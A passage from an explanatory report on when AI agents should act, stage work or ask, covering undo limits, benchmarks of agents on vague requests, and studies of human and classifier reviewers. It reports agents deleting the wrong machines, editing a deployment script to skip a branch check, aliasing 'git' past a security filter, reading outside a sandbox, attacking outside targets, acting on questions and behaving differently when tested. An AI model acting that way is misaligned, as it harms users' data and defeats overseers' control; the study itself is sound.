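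Pushing a secret to a repository discloses it, even if the agent removes every trace a minute later. If the repository is public, the owner cannot rule out that someone copied the secret. The usual remedy for a leaked password is to cancel it and issue a new one, which makes any copy worthless but does not reverse what a thief did in the meantime. A patient's notes have no such remedy because they cannot be reissued.

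A registry's rules limit when a maintainer can remove a **published package**. npm lets a maintainer remove a newly created package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and have a single owner. Removal is irreversible, and nobody can reuse the removed version number.

These limits exist because removing a package can itself do harm. ADTmag (2016) carried npm's apology for failing to protect its users from such removals, and a warning that a single removal could break thousands of projects. If a package no longer qualifies for removal, npm recommends deprecating it, which shows a warning to anyone who downloads it but leaves it available. Deprecation can at best compensate for a faulty version, which may already be running on other people's machines. Rejecting the version while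 it is still in npm's staging queue avoids these problems.

An **email** can be recovered only for a short time, if at all. Patil and colleagues note that nobody can unsend one after a certain point. When a mail service offers to undo a message by holding it briefly before delivery, it is staging the message with an automatic release. Once the message is delivered, the sender can only compensate for it. The hold helps a person who spots a typo just after pressing send, but it does little for someone whose agent writes to customers while they are at lunch, unless it lasts until they get back.

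A **purchase** usually allows compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action with another that reverses it, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique from the 1980s that breaks a long transaction into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, the software looks for alternatives and, if it finds none, cancels both bookings. A purchase with a known cancellation fee belongs in R2, but its class can change with time. A shop may cancel an order of eggs for free in the first few minutes, but after delivery the buyer has to ask for a refund.

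Designers disagree about what to do when no reversing action is known. Perera and colleagues' software assumes that the original action had no side effects. They call this a simplification, and it would be a bad assumption for an email. Waghmare and Sufi assume the worst and use R4. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks the action, and treats a cancellation fee as a loss that lowers an action's score.

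Blocking can also make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. These scores measure task completion, not harm prevented, so the blocks may still have been useful. But an agent that is never allowed to do anything irreversible will fail at many jobs that people want done.

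### Recovery in practice

Even where recovery is possible in principle, few public reports describe a full one. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 reports of people using recovery features in real work with coding agents and similar products. Only 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in 1 of 15 reports. For example, a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes to the project.

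Hapuarachchi warns that these figures are not failure rates, because people mostly file such reports when something breaks. None of the 38 products offered compensation for an agent's effects on outside services, a finding that depends less on who files reports. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in research, with a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. In Hapuarachchi's collection, plain records of what the agent had done worked best. They led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

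Leaving the repair to the agent can make things worse. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied simulated tasks in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that the agent then did harm in 24.6% of these cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something already done, and the others deleted a user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the cases involved older or small models, so current agents may well do better. But the mechanism is ordinary: the agent sees an error, rewrites its code and runs it again, even though the first run already placed the order.

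A lost confirmation causes similar trouble. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let actions such as payments succeed but withheld the confirmation from the agent. When the software simply tried again, it duplicated an effect in 53% of trials with two small models. Services can prevent this by giving the same request the same identifier each time and ignoring repeats. The duplicates disappeared on the payment and messaging tasks where the service supported this.

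The identifier should come from the software around the model. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model tended to invent a new identifier for the same operation, which defeats the purpose. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewinding the agent to an earlier point carries the same risk, because the agent loses its record of a payment that the bank has already made.

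### Limiting reach when undo is impossible

If an action can't be undone, a product can still limit the damage. Patil and colleagues call this "damage confinement". Their example is a user who accepts the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but does not want the agent to have access to a bank account.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon whose permission system is built around whether actions can be undone. The harness gives the agent tokens, each of which names what it covers, such as the folders the agent may change or the repositories it may push to. It also sorts tools into tiers, with read-only tools in the lowest. The next tier, "tame", holds tools whose effects L3M can reverse, such as file edits, and tools for which tokens limit everything they can reach. The agent can use tame tools without asking.

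Eisenach and colleagues state that L3M cannot undo a push. L3M still runs pushes without review because a person has already chosen where the agent may push, and the token restricts which branches it can write to. A general shell command has no such limits and cannot be undone either, so L3M sends it to a second model for review and consults the user if the two models cannot agree.

Waghmare and Sufi would put a push to a public repository in R4 and want a person to authorise it, while L3M allows it because of an earlier choice. Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware rule also exempts approved destinations, which narrows the gap. The schemes still differ in whether they first consider reversibility, which concerns what happens after a mistake, or reach, which concerns how large the mistake can be.

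In the earlier calculation, a good undo raises *r* and a limit on reach lowers *H*, and either can make review unnecessary. Suppose an agent can spend at most $50 and the shop gives no refunds. With a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors, a review prevents an expected loss of 25 cents but costs $10. The agent can therefore reasonably buy the printer paper without review, even though the purchase is irreversible. But the limit has to cover total spending, because a $50 limit per order would not stop an agent that loses the confirmation from ordering the paper six times.

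A fixed destination is a weaker limit than a fixed sum, because it controls where information goes but not what it contains. Eisenach and colleagues admit that an agent which can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to push, after which L3M can no longer control the key. If the only permitted destination is a private repository shared by five colleagues, the damage is probably small. If the repository is public, naming it in advance does not protect the key, and the agent needs either a check on the content before each push or no access to the key.

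## Whether agents recognise when they should stop or ask

Undo and limits on reach matter less if an agent stops by itself at the right moments. A permissive default would do little harm if the agent noticed every unclear or consequential request, because it could ask the user about those and still publish directly most of the time. Coding agents ask more often when they can't tell what a request refers to, but in the most detailed test so far they hardly reacted to how much damage a mistake could do.

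### Sixty-nine tasks in 32 wordings each

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, measures what agents do with a harmless request that leaves something out. Its 69 task families come from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They include deleting a stale branch, rolling back a release in a staging environment and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the manual of a real tool.

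Each task has 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how plainly the user states the action (four levels), how exactly they name its target (four levels) and how far a mistake would spread (two levels). The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the wording. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and made the other 31 by swapping phrases, so some may sound less natural than a colleague's request would.

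The agents worked in sealed containers with confirmations switched off. After each run, software identified what had changed in the files and services, then checked those changes against a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. The check ignored the agent's own report of success. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed, such as using a needlessly destructive command on the right branch.

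The paper's main result is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. Its abstract describes these figures as shares of all runs, but its introduction describes them as shares of the runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results fit the introduction. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted correctly in 21.4% of all runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%. It therefore acted in 48.4% of runs, and 27.0 is 55.8% of 48.4.

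| Agent and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs in which it acted | Asked the user, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
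| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Even the lower figures are poor, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from 2025, and the best current models would probably do better. The comparison between agents may stay relevant longer than the rates. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source agent, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier because it has a specific tool for it. Yet the model crossed a boundary in about 32% of all runs with each agent. The extra questions in Codex seem to have replaced unfinished plans and correct actions rather than boundary crossings.

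### One request, worded clearly and unclearly

One task family involves deleting a stale branch. The wordings below are invented but follow the benchmark's levels. Suppose a repository has three branches left over from tests, `test-login`, `test-search` and `test-payment`, and a colleague still uses the last two.

The clearest wording would be "Delete the branch `test-login` in the practice repository." Only one branch fits, so the agent can delete it without asking. If the user writes "Delete the old test branch" instead, all three branches fit. The agent can ask which one the user means, or look at the dates and guess. If it deletes `test-search`, it has deleted the wrong branch, and if it deletes all three, it has also deleted more than the user asked for.

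The user's intent can be unclear even when the target isn't. A user who writes "We probably don't need `test-login` any more" may want the agent to delete the branch or may be thinking aloud. Finally, the user might name the branch exactly but say that it is in the shared repository the company releases its product from. The command would be the same as in the practice repository, but a mistake would affect everyone.

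Averaged over all the tasks, these differences had very unequal effects.

| What the wording changes | Runs in which the agent acted | Share of those that stayed within bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Target, from exactly named to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intent, from plainest to least clear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Reach, from contained to shared or production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

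Vague targets caused by far the most damage. With the two columns combined, agents crossed a boundary in about 23% of all runs when the user named the target exactly and 54% when the target was vaguest. With the vaguest wording, they changed something they shouldn't have in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted, close to the 75% error rate of a random choice among four candidates. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents knew how to use the tools but picked a plausible object from the surrounding files instead of asking.

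Unclear intent did less harm than an unidentified branch. An agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out what to do with it, but skill with Git won't help it work out which branch the user meant.

The scoring is slightly unfair to the agents. Each task has one correct action, so an agent given the vaguest wording could succeed only by guessing, and asking a sensible question did not count as a success. A fairer criticism is that agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with that wording. Ji and colleagues had switched off confirmations, though, and an agent in that mode may reasonably infer that nobody is there to answer.

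The result for reach is the most worrying one for a permissive default, because agents acted almost as often on a shared or production system as on a contained one. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent given a vague target can see three branches and ask which one to delete, whereas a mention of production increases the danger but leaves no fact missing, so the agent has no obvious question to ask. Their test of reach was weaker than the others because it had only two levels, but all five combinations of agent and model showed similarly little difference between them.

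In the earlier calculation, the case for waiting depends on the size of the harm and how much of it the company can recover. An agent that asks only when it lacks a fact ignores both. It might ask which of two unimportant test branches to delete, then send a clearly specified email to 4,000 people without asking. The product would have to require caution for certain kinds of action, as OpenDev's prompt does for anything visible to others.

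How often agents exceeded the scope of the task also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs that involved issue trackers and similar tools and 16.0% of those that involved release pipelines, but in 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure. In the last two categories, one setting often controls many services, so a change meant for one service affects others too. Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure figure as a trend and not a precise estimate, because it comes from few tasks. They recommend full autonomy only for tasks that change a single, bounded object, and human approval for deployments.

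The easiest precaution for the manager in the pricing example is to refer to things by name. "Tell customers" leaves the agent to choose among the lists in the mailing tool, which may include former customers and people on a free trial. "Email the list called `current-subscribers`" removes that choice, though it doesn't address the $19.

### Questions that agents treat as instructions

Sometimes the user has not asked for any action. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how agents respond in this situation, using real conversations between programmers and Claude Code from a public collection. They cut each conversation off partway through and had one model simulate the user and the computer while another took over as the agent. In the "only questions" scenario, the user asks things like "How do we deploy this application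 to production?" or "Why is this slow?" and never requests a change.

Lim and Neo ran 100 conversations with each of three models, with at most three exchanges after the cut. A judging model checked whether the agent had done anything beyond reading and answering, such as editing a file. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 31 conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

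In one case, a user asked Kimi K3 why it had let a failure pass silently instead of stopping the run. The model agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, including a change unrelated to the question. When asked whether something was feasible, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another case, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that the user had asked a question and probably wanted an explanation, then edited the file anyway.

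These rates may overstate the problem. A person who checked ten of the conversations agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the judge was instructed to count but the person considered unimportant. Lim and Neo estimate that an equally lenient person would confirm 55% of the judge's positive findings. If this applied equally to all three models, the rates would fall to roughly 17, 8 and 3 in 100, though ten conversations are too few for a firm correction. Some users also phrase requests as questions, so someone who asks why a page is slow may want the agent to fix it.

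An unwanted edit in the workspace is easy to discard. The agents' prompt also told them not to commit or push unless the user asked, so the audit shows a tendency to act on questions more than a tendency to publish. But "How do we deploy this?" is an ordinary question, and under publish-by-default an agent that treats it as a request could release unfinished work to customers. Operator made the same mistake when it bought the eggs. A product could avoid most of the harm by requiring an explicit instruction before any action outside the workspace and never inferring one from a question.

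### Overwritten data and the wrong machines

An agent should also take care when somebody else's work is in the way. OpenAI tested this for GPT-5.6 by planting a user's unsaved changes and data in the agent's workspace and measuring how often the model avoided overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5. The smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73.

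Sol failed to avoid overwriting user data in about 17 of every 100 tasks, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5. The prompt may partly explain the difference. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them so that it could work more independently. An agent can also score well on avoidance by doing very little. On a stricter measure, which requires a correct result with the user's data intact, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, so each fell short in more than half of these deliberately difficult tasks.

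OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding sessions with both models and had a monitoring model grade their actions. Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. It attributes most of the problem to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its loose reading of instructions, which treats any action as allowed unless the user has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" it. Prompts that emphasised persistence made this worse.

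In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol looked in one place, didn't find machines with those names, and chose three others without asking. It shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped only when the user objected.

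This user had named the exact targets, as Ji and colleagues recommend. The instruction became unclear only when it no longer matched what the agent found. A confirmation at the start would not have helped, because the user would have approved deleting the three machines they had named. An agent therefore needs sound judgement throughout a task.

GPT-5.6 has also deleted home directories, which hold users' own files, while working in full-access mode. In that mode, only the model's judgement can prevent a mistaken command from harming the user's files. Like the losses at Replit and PocketOS, these deletions happened without an attacker or a malicious user.

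Messages carry the same risk. At Meta, an agent posted to an internal forum without being asked. Such a post stays inside the company, but colleagues can read it and act on it before anyone takes it down. If the agent had saved a draft instead, the person using it would have needed only one click to publish it.

### Newer models stop more often

GPT-6 Astra was much more careful than Sol in the simulated workplace tasks described earlier. OpenAI found that the share of tasks with any harmful or unauthorised result fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, and the share with destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. With the default confirmation policy, the overall rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so users who switch from Sol to Astra should expect a smaller improvement than the drop from 18.8% to 3.4%.

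A second test started just after the agent had run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have learned the answers.

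OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Milder flags appeared on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, which is concerning given what happened at PocketOS.

One of the 34 flags concerned a user who asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script accepted only the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the script and tried again. The case is arguable because the user had asked for that deployment. But that isn't the same as asking the agent to remove a safeguard, and the user may have had no authority to waive the company's rule. Astra could not have bypassed the rule by editing the script if the code host had enforced it.

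The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often tried to ask for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so it could behave differently on the real internet.

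The drop from 12% to 0.4% is encouraging for users who write careful instructions, but much still depends on them thinking of the right prohibition in advance.

Anthropic's models have similar lapses. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's report of rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in order to finish a user's task. In one, a security check blocked commands containing the word `git`, so the model defined an abbreviation for `git` and used that. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 had found incidents in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that in these the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

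Anthropic's 0.01% and OpenAI's 0.063% measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of completions, which are single replies from the model, and an agent may produce dozens of them in one task. At 50 replies per task, 0.01% of replies could mean incidents in as many as 0.5% of tasks. The companies also use different monitors and define incidents differently, so the figures can't be used to rank their models.

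### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

Tests have put the rate at which an agent oversteps at 68%, 3% and 0.063%, and most of that range comes from the choice of tasks. For example, an agent that oversteps on 20% of unclear requests and 0.1% of clear ones would have a rate of 20% on a test made up entirely of unclear requests, but about 0.3% in an office where one request in a hundred is unclear. UnderSpecBench gives every level of vagueness equal weight, and OpenAI deliberately made its workplace tasks hard. Both choices are good for comparing models, but real users don't phrase three requests in four vaguely, and colleagues or earlier messages often make the target clear.

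Replaying real work avoids that problem but introduces others. OpenAI warns that its employees' sessions differ from outside use, since they often run at the highest reasoning effort, where Sol was especially persistent. OpenAI's monitoring also relied largely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to lapses being harder to detect rather than less frequent.

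Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the replayed sessions, Astra's reasoning referred to a possible evaluation more than three times as often as Sol's did. That doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. However, this excludes only tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down.

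Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the newest results, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can tell how far, or in which direction, to adjust the audit results.

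The uncertainty matters because the plausible rates lead to different defaults. With the earlier figures for the email, waiting is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than 0.2% of the time. Astra's rate is 3.0% on hard workplace tasks, 15 times that threshold, but 0.063% in replayed coding sessions, less than a third of it. The lower figure also leaves out ordinary mistakes. An agent that types $19 instead of $25 or $29 has not exceeded its authority, so the error is not one that OpenAI's monitor is meant to flag.

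A company can measure a more relevant error rate on its own work by staging its agent's emails for a while and counting how many the manager has to correct. If the manager catches every error and finds none in 1,500 emails, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.2%. If the manager catches only half of the errors, the same confidence requires 3,000 emails with no errors found.

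## Whether people or a second model catch dangerous actions

Most of the earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches half of an agent's mistakes. Staging and confirmation both depend on that rate, because a release step offers no protection if the person approves it without checking. In a 2026 Anthropic test, paid software testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

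Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful could run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

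The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both stopped the same 137 commands. The classifier blocked another 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

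If a command could run only with approval from both the person and the classifier, 943 would have been stopped, 6 more than with the classifier alone and 800 more than with the person alone. Gaining those 6 would require the person to go back to answering every prompt.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had caught these as often as they caught the rest. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models, so a person is a weaker backup than you would expect from the 13.6% figure.

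The testers may have caught fewer dangerous commands than developers would at work, because they had no data of their own to lose and didn't know the project well enough to notice that a command was out of place. The commands were also the kind that auto mode's classifier is designed to find. A test with wrong prices or misdirected emails would favour the person who gave the instructions. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the classifier would probably still catch more clearly dangerous commands than developers would.

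The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' drop may reflect which of them got that far, since a tester who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

These rates would change the earlier result for the pricing email, where a mistake costs $10,000 and the agent errs 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $13.60 per email, so a $10 review barely pays for itself. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the review prevents an expected loss of $5 and isn't worth doing. People may well read an email more carefully than a shell command, but a company shouldn't assume, without checking, that they catch half the errors.

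### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something as it is repeated. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked people's responses to permission warnings for three weeks and found that they heeded the warnings much less by the end. When the warnings kept changing their appearance, the decline was slower and the warnings kept most of their effect.

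Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. The experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that people who get used to ordinary notifications also start to disregard security warnings, even if they can tell the two apart when they think about it. Making the warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the problem. This matters for coding agents because a request to run the tests and a request to delete a database may appear in the same box with the same two buttons.

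People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* examined more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. A likely reason is that most people seldom see these warnings, and they usually indicate a real problem. By contrast, most of an agent's permission prompts are for harmless commands.

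People also did much better than 13.6% in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

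There were only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Refusal rates also varied widely by action. About 79% of participants refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, so some of the "misses" may not be mistakes.

In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. This is a problem for any product that sends uncertain cases to the user, as Kiro does, because an action the model correctly refers will still go ahead if the user clicks "allow".

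A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they settled very little in advance, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan recruited some of its members separately, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomised.

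### How users loosen strict defaults

A strict default protects only the people who keep it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share of users with their own rules for allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

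If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, people catch about 10% overall. The true figure is probably lower, since many users who keep the prompts have written rules that skip them for the riskiest commands.

Users who accept "don't ask again" may not want the rule it creates; they may only want to finish their work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. How closely practitioners checked requests varied with their trust in the agent, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so products shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

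Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

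Some users tighten their settings for a few actions instead. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who use auto mode for most of their work. One, at the software company Gusto, checks each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Another, at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common the practice is. But the arrangement makes sense, because someone who sees only a few prompts, all about things that matter, has less reason to stop reading them.

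### What automated reviewers miss

The 89% from the tester study is close to OpenAI's result for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. OpenAI created these cases artificially because its real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the figure depends on how well they resemble what agents really do.

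Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did worse on real work, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions collected from employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This is consistent with the tester study, since few of the testers were checking carefully.

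Auto mode has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. That test included attacks Anthropic had seen, but the gain seems to extend to new ones. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, though it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

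Automated reviewers do far worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the proper scope. More than a third of all the agent's changes were file edits within the project, which auto mode allows without review, but the classifier also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did judge.

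In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions respectively. They could hardly tell these actions from permitted ones. For example, Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the permitted ones. Switching to a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

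This is probably because nobody had told the reviewers the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the data the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted owner, environment and component, the same reviewers did much better at judging the same actions.

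| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests come from a repeat of the first test. Such judgements can vary considerably between attempts. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly approved 13 of the same 24 actions on one attempt, 10 on another and 16 on a third.

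Codex's reviewer made a different kind of error once it had the scope. In one run, it rated authorisation low for 30 medium-risk actions but still approved 16 of them, mostly because their effects seemed small or reversible. A user who has said whose files the agent may delete would probably expect the reviewer to enforce that limit, even for small deletions.

Adding a sentence that stated the task's scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the full tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's sentence often won't be. But even a mostly complete sentence from a user may prevent more mistakes than a better reviewer would.

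### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

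The difference may not be due to auto mode, because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was optional at the time, and people who chose it may have had more experience or safer tasks. If users follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes by hand, the most dangerous work will be in the manual group, which makes manual approval look worse.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, hypothetically, the monitoring flagged 1 in 100 auto mode sessions but 1 in 300 manual ones, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.024% of all auto mode sessions and 0.021% of manual ones, which reverses the order. On the other hand, Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more work, comparing by session is unfair to auto mode.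 A trial that randomly assigned willing users to either mode would avoid most of these problems.

### Whether people review finished work better

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This gives some support to staging, where the reviewer also makes one judgement about a whole piece of work. However, users often reject a plan just because they want something done differently, so the 39% measures engagement more than detection of danger. Plans are also much shorter than most finished changes.

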